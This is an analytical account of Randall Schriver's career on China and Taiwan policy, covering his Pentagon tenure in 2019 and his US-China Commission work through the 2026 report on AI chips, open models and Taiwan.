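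In the most discussed passage on Taiwan, the department introduced Singapore, Taiwan, New Zealand and Mongolia together as democratic partners and then referred to "all four countries". Under the one-China policy, American officials normally avoid calling Taiwan a country. The word "countries" could have been a deliberate signal or loose drafting. In the section on Taiwan itself, the department repeated the standard commitments under the Taiwan Relations Act and announced no change in recognition. It said that American administrations had notified Congress of more than $22 billion in arms sales to Taiwan since 2008, and that Taiwan needed weapons that were "mobile, survivable, and effective".

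Schriver's office was the department's focal point for Asia policy, so it very likely drafted much of the Indo-Pacific strategy report, although the published text names no drafters. A quotation from his speech at Stanford that April, about how a strong Taiwan could deter aggression, appears beside the Taiwan section. He presented the report's findings at a public event on 26 June (Heritage Foundation, *The Department of Defense's Indo-Pacific Strategy*, 2019).

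In *Testimony on ARIA Implementation and the Indo-Pacific Strategy*, given to a Senate subcommittee on 16 October, Schriver (2019) said the Indo-Pacific strategy was "not a new strategy" and that it explained how the National Defense Strategy of 2018, issued under Mattis, applied to the region. A writer in The Diplomat (2019) argued that its three lines of work continued the Obama administration's "rebalance" to Asia and closely followed the priorities of Ashton Carter, Obama's last defence secretary. Analysts at the Pacific Forum, a research institute in Hawaii, also found more continuity than change in the military part of the policy.

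The alliances, forward bases and joint exercises that US policy relied on long predate 2019, but Schriver's description of China had changed more sharply. In 2003 he had described relations with Beijing to senators as cooperative. In October 2019 he told them that Washington had "patiently hoped" the Communist Party would see the value of cooperation, and that its conduct in Hong Kong, Xinjiang and the South China Sea had "dashed that hope".

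### Taiwan's F-16s

In 2011, Schriver had asked the Obama administration to sell Taiwan new F-16 fighters, but it did not. In August 2019, the Trump administration agreed to sell Taiwan 66 F-16C/D Block 70 fighters for an estimated $8 billion, the first sale of new fighters to Taiwan since 1992. The price was an upper estimate that also covered spare engines, radars and support. By the Pentagon's count, the sale was worth about a third of all the arms sales to Taiwan notified to Congress in the previous eleven years.

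A large government-to-government arms sale of this kind goes through several steps:

1. Taiwan sends Washington a formal request.
2. Pentagon staff study whether the weapon suits Taiwan's defence and work out the equipment and the price.
3. The State Department decides whether to approve the sale. For one as sensitive as this, the president has the final say.
4. The administration formally notifies Congress, which has thirty days to pass a joint resolution blocking the sale.
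5. If Congress does not block it, the United States makes a formal offer, and Taiwan signs it.

Schriver's office was most influential at the second step. President Donald Trump announced his approval on 18 August, and the State Department notified Congress two days later. Trump made the decision, although Schriver had advocated such a sale for eight years and helped run the office that prepared it.

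Schriver made his fullest public case for the aircraft before the approval, at a press briefing on 3 May (Schriver, 2019, *Briefing and Q&A on Military and Security Developments in China*). He refused to comment on a sale still under consideration, but a reporter asked what in China's military development could justify it. Schriver said the threat was growing in the air, on the surface and under water, and that China might bring its most modern fighter, the J-20, into service that year. He also said Taiwan's people needed "a boost in their own confidence" and visible support from friends because Beijing was isolating Taiwan. When another reporter asked whether trade talks with Beijing had affected the sales, he did not answer that part of the question.

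The second reason is stronger. The J-20 is a generation ahead of the F-16, a difference Schriver treated as important elsewhere in the briefing, so 66 F-16s would not offset it. The F-16s are also not an obvious fit with the Pentagon's preference for mobile weapons that can survive an attack, because fighters need runways, which Chinese missiles can hit. Sea mines and truck-mounted missiles, which Schriver had praised in 2017, are easier to hide. The F-16's advantage over these weapons is in peacetime. By 2019 Chinese bombers and fighters were flying patrols around Taiwan, and Taiwan needed aircraft to meet them.

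Lockheed Martin builds the F-16, and the Project 2049 Institute listed the company among its corporate funders in 2018. This raises the same question about conflicts of interest as his earlier advocacy did. The funding is weak evidence of influence on this sale, because Schriver had publicly argued for the aircraft in 2011 and the final decision came from above him.

China demanded that Washington cancel the sale and threatened sanctions against the companies involved. Schriver had predicted in 2014 that Beijing's reactions to such sales would remain manageable. The sale went ahead, so the threat failed in the short term.

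### The Xinjiang remarks

Schriver also made his best-known statement in office at the 3 May briefing, which was about the Pentagon's annual report to Congress on China's military. In his prepared remarks, he noted that the Communist Party's top military body had taken sole control of the People's Armed Police, the main force for internal security. He then said the party was using security forces for the "mass imprisonment of Chinese Muslims in concentration camps".

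When a reporter asked why he had chosen that term, Schriver cited the scale of the detention, which he put at a million or more people, and "likely closer to 3 million", from a population of about 10 million. He said that this scale, together with the Chinese government's goals and its public comments, made the description appropriate.

The defence of the term "concentration camp" rests on the scale and purpose of the detentions. Schriver's use fits the term's older and broader meaning, the mass detention of a civilian group without ordinary trials. Many listeners would associate the term with the Holocaust, but Schriver did not claim that China was killing detainees as Nazi Germany had.

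His upper figure, 3 million, is harder to defend. The Pentagon report he was presenting put the number at more than 1 million, according to The Day's *Pentagon cites China's progress in building missiles in military report*. Sam Brownback, the US ambassador for religious freedom, also spoke of "over a million" in an interview quoted in Radio Free Asia's *US Officials Step up Calls For End to China’s Uyghur Internment Camps* (2019). In August 2018, a member of a UN human rights committee had cited credible reports of about a million detainees. Adrian Zenz, a German researcher who studied Chinese government documents, estimated in March 2019 that up to 1.5 million people were or had been in detention, but acknowledged that the figure was speculative. Schriver may have had access to classified estimates, but he gave no source for his figure.

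Chinese officials called Schriver's description prejudicial and inconsistent with the facts. Beijing says the sites are vocational training centres that protect people from Islamic extremism. In a Reuters report carried by NDTV, former detainees described torture during interrogation, crowded cells and daily political indoctrination so harsh that some people killed themselves. Razor wire and watchtowers surround some of the sites.

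The South China Morning Post's *Pentagon’s top official on Asia policy, Randall Schriver, quits his post* credits him as the first American official to use the term. Cheng and Eckert call him one of the first. He used it deliberately, in prepared remarks, but it is unclear whether Shanahan or the White House had approved it. In June he told a conference on the Uyghurs, the largest Muslim group affected, that such treatment could radicalise people and destabilise the region.

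### His statements on the PLA

The Department of Defense (2019) explained when it announced the briefing that Congress requires the annual China report and that the Pentagon coordinates it with other agencies before publication. Schriver's opening summary therefore gave the government's agreed view. His answers to reporters afterwards are better evidence of his own judgement, and they were often more careful than his reputation as a China hawk would suggest.

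| Subject | What Schriver told reporters |
|---|---|
| Ballistic and cruise missiles | "Tremendous progress"; one of China's areas of excellence |
| Cyber and space | Rapid progress |
| Artificial intelligence | One of several new fields, with hypersonics, in which China had "invested a lot" |
| Hypersonic weapons | China had tested a glide vehicle; he had no estimate of when it would enter service |
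| Nuclear forces on land, at sea and in the air | China was heading towards all three, but he would not say it had them yet |
| Training, command and intelligence | Less complex and less well integrated than in American forces |

A reporter asked Schriver whether China's goal of a "world-class" military by 2049 meant that it was still decades behind. He said that China had "niche areas of excellence" and other areas where it needed work. He conceded that the PLA could overtake the United States in total numbers of ships or aircraft, but thought that modern equipment and technology would matter more.

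He also described how China acquired foreign technology through cyber theft, targeted investment and Chinese nationals with access to it. In 2018 the targets had included aviation and anti-submarine technology. When a reporter asked whether the Pentagon's efforts against cyber theft were working, he said the Chinese remained "very aggressive" and that the main change was greater American awareness. He wanted American companies working in China to understand that they might eventually have to choose between that market and Pentagon contracts.

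Schriver claimed limited success in the South China Sea. He said China had built up and armed its outposts but did not control the sea, almost all of which it claimed, because American and other ships and aircraft still operated there. This is a fair way to judge the legal claim but a less reassuring way to judge the military balance, since the missiles were still in place. He raised the possibility of further penalties, such as the earlier withdrawal of China's invitation to RIMPAC, a large American-led naval exercise. He added that the penalties did not have to be in the South China Sea if China could see what they were for.

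On 1 October 2019, the seventieth anniversary of the People's Republic, Schriver called competition with China "the defining challenge of our generation", according to the Brookings Institution's *Highlights* (2019). Two weeks later he told the Senate subcommittee that the United States was competing because China's leaders had decided that they were in competition with it. He also said that China had begun to export facial recognition software and systems for monitoring every aspect of a person's life, which was the closest he came in this testimony to discussing the uses of artificial intelligence.

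In both the May briefing and the October testimony, he insisted that competition need not lead to conflict. He told reporters that the Pentagon did not use the words "enemy" or "adversary" for China, and told senators that the aim was neither confrontation nor containment. Beijing had reason to doubt the claim about containment. American officials were arming Taiwan, strengthening alliances around China and trying to limit what China could gain from its island bases, and such measures can look like containment from Beijing.

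### Resignation and award

The Pentagon announced Schriver's resignation on 12 December 2019. Its spokesman, Jonathan Hoffman, said Schriver had a young family and had spent two years in an intense job with a lot of foreign travel, according to The Washington Times (2019). Hoffman called Schriver's expertise on the region "unmatched in the department" and said Schriver was looking to move to another position.

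The Washington Times mentioned reports that Schriver had differed with other senior officials on China, and the South China Morning Post cited a Foreign Policy article that named friction with the administration as one cause of his departure. But Cheng and Eckert's sources said he had been thinking of leaving for some time for personal reasons, and one said he had worked well with all three defence secretaries. These explanations can all be partly true, and none of the accounts identifies a particular decision over which he resigned.

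Schriver was also one of several officials to leave Rood's policy organisation within six months. Rood's deputy left in July, the assistant secretary for international security affairs in October, and another senior official in November (Bertuca, 2019, *Schriver leaving Pentagon*). That pattern suggests wider trouble in the organisation, although it does not explain Schriver's own choice. Military Times (2019) reported that governments in the region had generally viewed him favourably, as a traditional Republican voice on defence.

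Schriver's term ended on 31 December 2019. David Helvey, who had run the office before Schriver arrived, took over in an acting role, and the post had no Senate-confirmed holder until Ely Ratner took office in July 2021. The Pentagon gave Schriver its Medal for Distinguished Public Service, the department's highest award for political appointees and private citizens.

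## The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, since 2022

Schriver joined the commission two years after he left the Pentagon. It investigates policy questions and publishes its findings and advice, which Congress is free to ignore. It cannot make policy itself, such as by approving an arms sale or stopping a shipment of chips.

### How the commission works

Each party's leaders in the House and the Senate appoint three of the commission's twelve members, normally for two-year terms. Members can keep outside jobs. Schriver chairs the board of the Project 2049 Institute and is on the advisory board of the Sasakawa Peace Foundation USA, according to the commission. Cassano had earlier traced grants from that foundation to the institute.

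Schriver's page on the commission's website dates from January 2022, so his first appointment came that month or shortly before. John Thune, the Senate Republican leader, reappointed him for a term ending in December 2027. Mitch McConnell held Thune's post in 2022, so he probably made the first appointment.

Schriver was vice chair for the 2025 report and became chair for the 2026 one. Reva Price had made the same move a year earlier, and the two offices alternate between the parties' appointees. Schriver therefore became chair at least as much because of this rotation as because of any contest over policy.

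The commission works in a yearly cycle:

1. Commissioners choose topics and question outside experts at public hearings. For the 2025 report they held six hearings with 50 witnesses.
2. Government agencies, the armed forces and foreign officials brief them, sometimes in secret.
3. The commissioners vote on a report, which now usually comes out in November. Sensitive material goes into a classified annex, according to the U.S.-China Commission's *2025 Annual Report to Congress* (2025).
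4. Members of Congress decide whether to turn any of the recommendations into law.

On 2 March 2026, Schriver opened the second hearing of the cycle, on undersea competition (*Opening Statement of Chair Hon. Randall Schriver*, 2026). By November the subject had become a chapter of the commission's annual report. The commission asked Congress to protect undersea cables better, extend American jurisdiction over deliberate damage to them and do more repair work with allies, according to Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026).

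The trade briefing *Tightening Export Controls Among Recommendations of Annual China Report* describes the commission as "generally hardline" on China. Both parties choose its members, so agreement among the members indicates that a proposal has some support in each party. That agreement is weak evidence of how people who doubt the need for a hard line would view the proposal.

### Military AI and the "Manhattan Project" proposal

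On 1 February 2024 the commission, which then had only seven members, including Schriver, held a hearing on emerging technologies. Commissioners Jacob Helberg and Michael Wessel chaired it. One of the three panels dealt with China's effort to transform its armed forces through AI and quantum technology. The witnesses on that panel were Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security and two RAND researchers, Nathan Beauchamp-Mustafaga and Edward Parker.

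The co-chairs, not Schriver, made the opening arguments in the transcript of the U.S.-China Commission's *Current and Emerging Technologies in U.S.-China Economic and National Security Competition* (2024). Helberg called AI "a factory for intelligence" that could find a flaw in software, locate tanks in a satellite image or anticipate an adversary's response. He argued that the United States could deter a great-power war only if it stayed ahead in technology. He said "parity means the West is losing" because China has four times as many people, so if it caught up in technology and productivity, it could have four times the economy and perhaps four times the military.

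Helberg's arithmetic assumes equal productivity, which is much harder to reach than equal technology. Japan and western Europe have had access to much the same technology as the United States for decades without matching its output per person. Wessel argued more narrowly that export controls, government limits on selling sensitive goods to particular countries or buyers, had hindered some of Beijing's efforts to acquire advanced technology. He also warned that the United States could come to depend on Chinese suppliers.

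In November 2024 the commission asked Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems at least as good as people at every kind of mental work. Under the proposal, Congress would authorise multi-year contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The defence secretary would give AI supplies the highest priority rating, so suppliers would fill those orders before others.

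Schriver very likely voted for the 2024 report that contained this proposal. He was a commissioner that year, and Price (2025), in *Opening Statement of Chair Reva Price*, said that the commission had "once again" produced a unanimous report, which implies that the 2024 report was unanimous too. But voting for a whole report is weak evidence of enthusiasm for one item in it. The proposal follows closely from Helberg's argument at the February hearing, and Schriver did not take it up in his own statements at the release of the commission's next report.

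Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang made the best-known objection in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They argued that a government crash programme to secure an American lead would be hard to hide and could bring on a crisis, because a rival that feared permanent defeat would not wait for it to succeed. China might steal the technology, or sabotage the project through cyberattacks or even strikes on data centres.

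The usual reply is a version of Helberg's point about parity. If China is going to pursue AGI anyway, American restraint would give up the lead without making anyone safer. This is a good answer to people who want the United States to slow down on its own, but it is less effective against Hendrycks and his co-authors, who argue that the prospect of a decisive American lead would provoke the attack. The reply also depends on China running the same race, an assumption that the commission's own researchers later complicated.

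### The 2025 report and Schriver's statement

The report of 18 November 2025, again unanimous, covered space, energy, supply chains and China's manufacturing base, among other subjects, and made 28 recommendations. One asked Congress to consider a single agency for "economic statecraft". It would absorb the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which licenses exports of advanced chips, and the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control, which administers sanctions, among other offices. The commission cited China's "systematic and persistent evasion" of export controls and sanctions. One agency could use both tools against the same smuggling network, though merging the offices would take time and would not by itself add investigators.

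In Schriver (2025), *Opening Statement Randall Schriver, Vice Chair*, Schriver focused on Taiwan, the PLA, space and China's partnerships with Russia, Iran and North Korea. He did not mention AI or export controls. He may have divided the material with Price, who spoke before him, but the choice also fits his career, which he had spent mostly on Taiwan and the Chinese military.

He listed equipment that the PLA had introduced in the past year and could use to invade Taiwan: self-propelled landing barges, the world's largest amphibious assault ship, and hypersonic missiles that could hit American warships. He also said that Chinese incursions into Taiwan's air defence identification zone had risen from 20 in 2019 to 3,075 in 2024, and were on course to grow by another third in 2025.

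The percentage is correct but makes the change harder to grasp, because the starting number was so small. An air defence identification zone, where a government asks approaching aircraft to identify themselves, is also much larger than a country's own airspace, and flying through it is not an invasion of territory. Even so, the absolute figures imply an average of more than eight incursions a day in 2024, and Taiwan's air force has to decide how to respond to them.

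His most developed argument was that Beijing might commit what he called "opportunistic aggression", moving against Taiwan while a war in Europe or the Middle East tied down American forces. He said Russia could not sustain its war in Ukraine without Chinese economic and industrial help, and Iran could not fund its armed allies without Chinese oil purchases. His argument is more plausible than a theory of a single alliance because it does not depend on the four governments coordinating their plans. But it assumes Beijing would believe that a distracted United States would be unable or unwilling to respond, and Schriver offered no evidence for that. One of the commission's main recommendations addressed the danger of opportunistic aggression.

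He also drew on commissioners' trips to the Philippines, Indonesia, Vietnam and Cambodia, which did not include a stop in China. He reported that people in all four countries had told the commissioners they would welcome more American economic and security engagement.

### The visit to China, July 2026

On 18 July 2026, Schriver and his vice chair, Mike Kuiken, left with a bipartisan delegation for Beijing, Hangzhou and Shanghai, the commission's first trip to mainland China since 2019. The visit came two months after President Trump met Xi Jinping in Beijing (Wu, 2026, *US party heads to China to examine national security implications of*, South China Morning Post).

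"We are not traveling to reset the relationship. We are traveling to understand it," Schriver said in a statement that the U.S.-China Commission (2026) released on departure. He wanted to test the commission's analysis against "the ground truth" and to hear from Americans and Chinese at the centre of the competition. Kuiken thought too much of the debate in Washington relied on assumptions "a few years out of date".

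The commission had asked to meet Chinese officials, scholars and leaders of companies working on AI, robotics and biotechnology. By its own account, the delegation met Chinese officials, think tanks and business representatives, as well as American diplomats and companies, and discussed AI, biotechnology, local business conditions, and economic and regional security. But Kuiken said they had been unable to get many of the meetings they wanted, including some with China's leading technology companies, "and that is itself a data point".

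Schriver was more positive, saying the trip had tested the commission's analysis in several areas, as he had hoped. His hosts had disagreed with parts of the annual report, and he welcomed the debate. "An honest airing of disagreement is more useful than a polite one," he said in the statement released by the U.S.-China Commission (2026). He did not identify the disputed findings or say whether the discussions had changed his mind about any of them.

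Kuiken's remark suggests that the commissioners could learn only a limited amount about AI on the trip. Officials and think tanks can explain Chinese policy, but the companies know how well their models work and how badly they need American chips. A refusal to meet could mean that a company had something to hide, or only that its managers saw no benefit in talking to a body that recommends restrictions on Chinese technology. Kuiken said the commission would try to return at least once a year, a plan also reported by Li (2026) in *US congressional group plans annual visits to China after trade trip*.

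The visit did not mean that Schriver had softened his views. Talking to Beijing is consistent with his insistence in 2019 that competition need not lead to conflict.

### A glossary and a study of open models

AI took up more of the commission's work in the year Schriver was chair. In March 2026 its researchers published *Two Loops*, a study of China's open models. The developer of an open model publishes the trained system so that others can download, run and modify it. Most leading American models are closed, so customers can use them only through the company's own service or its partners.

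The researchers argued that open models and manufacturing strengthen each other. Free models make it cheap to put AI into factories, warehouses and robots. Those machines produce data about physical work that is hard to collect any other way, and developers can use it to improve the next models. American companies might therefore keep the best scores on standard tests and still fall behind in industry.

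The commission had described a race to build AGI first in 2024, whereas the strategy in *Two Loops* depends on putting adequate systems to work as widely as possible. China can pursue both, since its laboratories can work on AGI while its factories install cheaper models. Even so, a crash programme for AGI would do little to meet the industrial challenge. One step in the argument of *Two Loops* is also uncertain, because data from one factory's robots may not be much use in another, and competing companies may not share it.

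On 25 June the commission published a glossary of AI terms for Congress and the public. In his most direct public statement on competition in AI, Schriver commented that the contest with China "carries real stakes for our security and our economy" and that "clear, common language is the foundation for sound policy." The U.S.-China Commission's *A Plain-English Guide to the AI Tech Stack* (2026) also quotes Kuiken, who called the glossary a "decoder ring" and named chiplets, diffusion and open models among the terms that now matter in policy.

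The U.S.-China Commission's *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026) explains that a factory cannot convert a deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography machine into an extreme ultraviolet (EUV) one. DUV machines print circuits on silicon with light of roughly 193 to 248 nanometres. The most advanced chips generally require EUV, a newer method that uses different optics, light sources and materials. Legislators considering export controls need to know that China could not upgrade a DUV machine to EUV, but could still use it to make some advanced chips.

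Schriver commented on the quality of the debate and did not endorse any particular control. He promised to keep the glossary current, a modest but practical aim for a body whose main audience is legislators and their staff.

### The 2026 annual report

The commission released its report on 18 November 2026, with opening statements by Schriver and Kuiken. The U.S.-China Commission's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) has ten chapters, including one on data and one on China's bid to control the AI technology stack. The stack consists of the layers that AI depends on, from chips and the machines that make them to data, models and applications. There are 30 recommendations, ten of which the commission marked as most important. Radio Free Asia described the main ones on technology:

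| Subject | What the commission asked Congress to do |
|---|---|
| Chinese open-weight AI models | Require independent security assessments and time-limited authorisation for use in critical infrastructure, national security and work with sensitive personal data; require clearer disclosure of where models come from |
| Advanced AI chips | Amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 so that exporters to China must certify that a sale will not take manufacturing or AI capacity that the United States needs |
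| Personal data | Make data brokers obtain consent before selling or sharing it, and ban transfers of sensitive data to people under the jurisdiction of China or other foreign adversaries even with consent |

The commission made these recommendations collectively, and Schriver's part in drafting them is unknown. The proposal on models is narrower than a ban, since a shop could still use a Chinese model for advertising, while an electricity company might need approval to run one. The risks also depend on how a company uses the model. Its data leaves the country if it sends questions to a service in China, but can stay if it downloads the model and runs it on its own computers. Even then, the model could write insecure code or behave in ways its users fail to detect.

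At the time, the Trump administration was considering a lighter measure that might require American companies to disclose publicly that they use Chinese models, without restricting that use, according to the Reuters report *China seeks advanced Nvidia chips for AI weapons despite US curbs* (AsiaOne, 2026). Disclosure would cost less to administer and be less likely to anger industry or Beijing. But it would rely on customers and investors to react, whereas the commission's plan would have experts examine a model before anyone used it in a sensitive place.

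The proposal on chips addresses scarcity. It would require exporters to certify that a sale did not divert advanced wafers, high-bandwidth memory or packaging capacity from American needs. The certificate would not have to cover whether the Chinese buyer had military connections, which other export rules address. If chips became plentiful, exporters could easily provide the certificate and the new restriction would have little effect.

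#### Nvidia chips and the PLA

The commission's most widely reported finding was that the PLA is seeking Nvidia's advanced chips for "intelligentised warfare", its term for using AI in weapons, command systems and logistics, and to find and strike targets. In 2019 Schriver had told reporters only that China had invested heavily in AI, whereas the commission was more specific about what was holding China back.

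Chinese AI chips, including Huawei's Ascend and Cambricon's Siyuan, still trail those of the American companies Nvidia and AMD. China is also behind in making advanced logic chips, memory and chipmaking equipment, and has no equal to CUDA, the Nvidia software on which many AI developers rely. The commission called the resulting gap in computing power "substantial, largely due to U.S. export controls" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *US commission says China's military is seeking Nvidia's most advanced chips*).

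It also found that Chinese companies were getting around the controls by remotely using Nvidia chips in data centres outside China, in countries such as Malaysia. The Commerce Department issued rules against this practice in the same week as the report, so the published report cannot have prompted them.

Procurement records show that units connected with the PLA repeatedly sought Nvidia's A100, H100, H800 and H200 chips between 2019 and 2025, according to *算力缺口「相當大」！美國會年度報告* (吳, 2026), an article on the Taiwanese news site Newtalk. The planned uses included cybersecurity, nuclear simulation and AI development. More recently, Northwestern Polytechnical University, which is under American sanctions, bought H200 chips and rented computing power.

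A request to buy a chip does not prove that the unit received it. Nvidia chips in China are also not always evidence of evasion, because Washington had licensed some sales of the company's Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200. Stan reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of Hopper chips in China in the third quarter of 2026 before it stopped shipping them. That figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's statement that the controls have effectively shut it out of China's AI data-centre market. Reuters separately identified more than $3 billion in Chinese computing projects that used restricted Nvidia chips.

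The controls can be effective without being airtight, since the PLA has to look for intermediaries to get around them but still finds some. But if the argument of *Two Loops* is right, a lead in computing power is less decisive than it seems, because not all the cheap models in Chinese factories need the best chips.

#### Taiwan

Taiwan, the subject Schriver knows best, connects the military and technological parts of the report. The commission warned that Beijing was developing the ability to blockade or quarantine the island, which might let it apply severe pressure without a full invasion. In a quarantine, Chinese ships would control which traffic could enter or leave, perhaps under the pretext of law enforcement. Either measure could disrupt the world's semiconductor supply, according to *美國會報告揭中國正結合多重手段加大對台灣施壓「恐擾亂全球半導體供應」* (張, 2026), a Newtalk article based on a report by Turkey's Anadolu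 agency.

The commission also said that the PLA was continuing to modernise towards its 2027 goal of readiness for a possible Taiwan conflict. That goal concerns capability and does not mean that China's leaders have decided to attack. A year earlier Schriver had emphasised ships and missiles suited to an invasion. In 2026 the commission also addressed the danger of a blockade, for which Taiwan would need stores of food and fuel as well as arms. Its recommendations included steps to help Taiwan withstand Chinese pressure and to strengthen semiconductor production.
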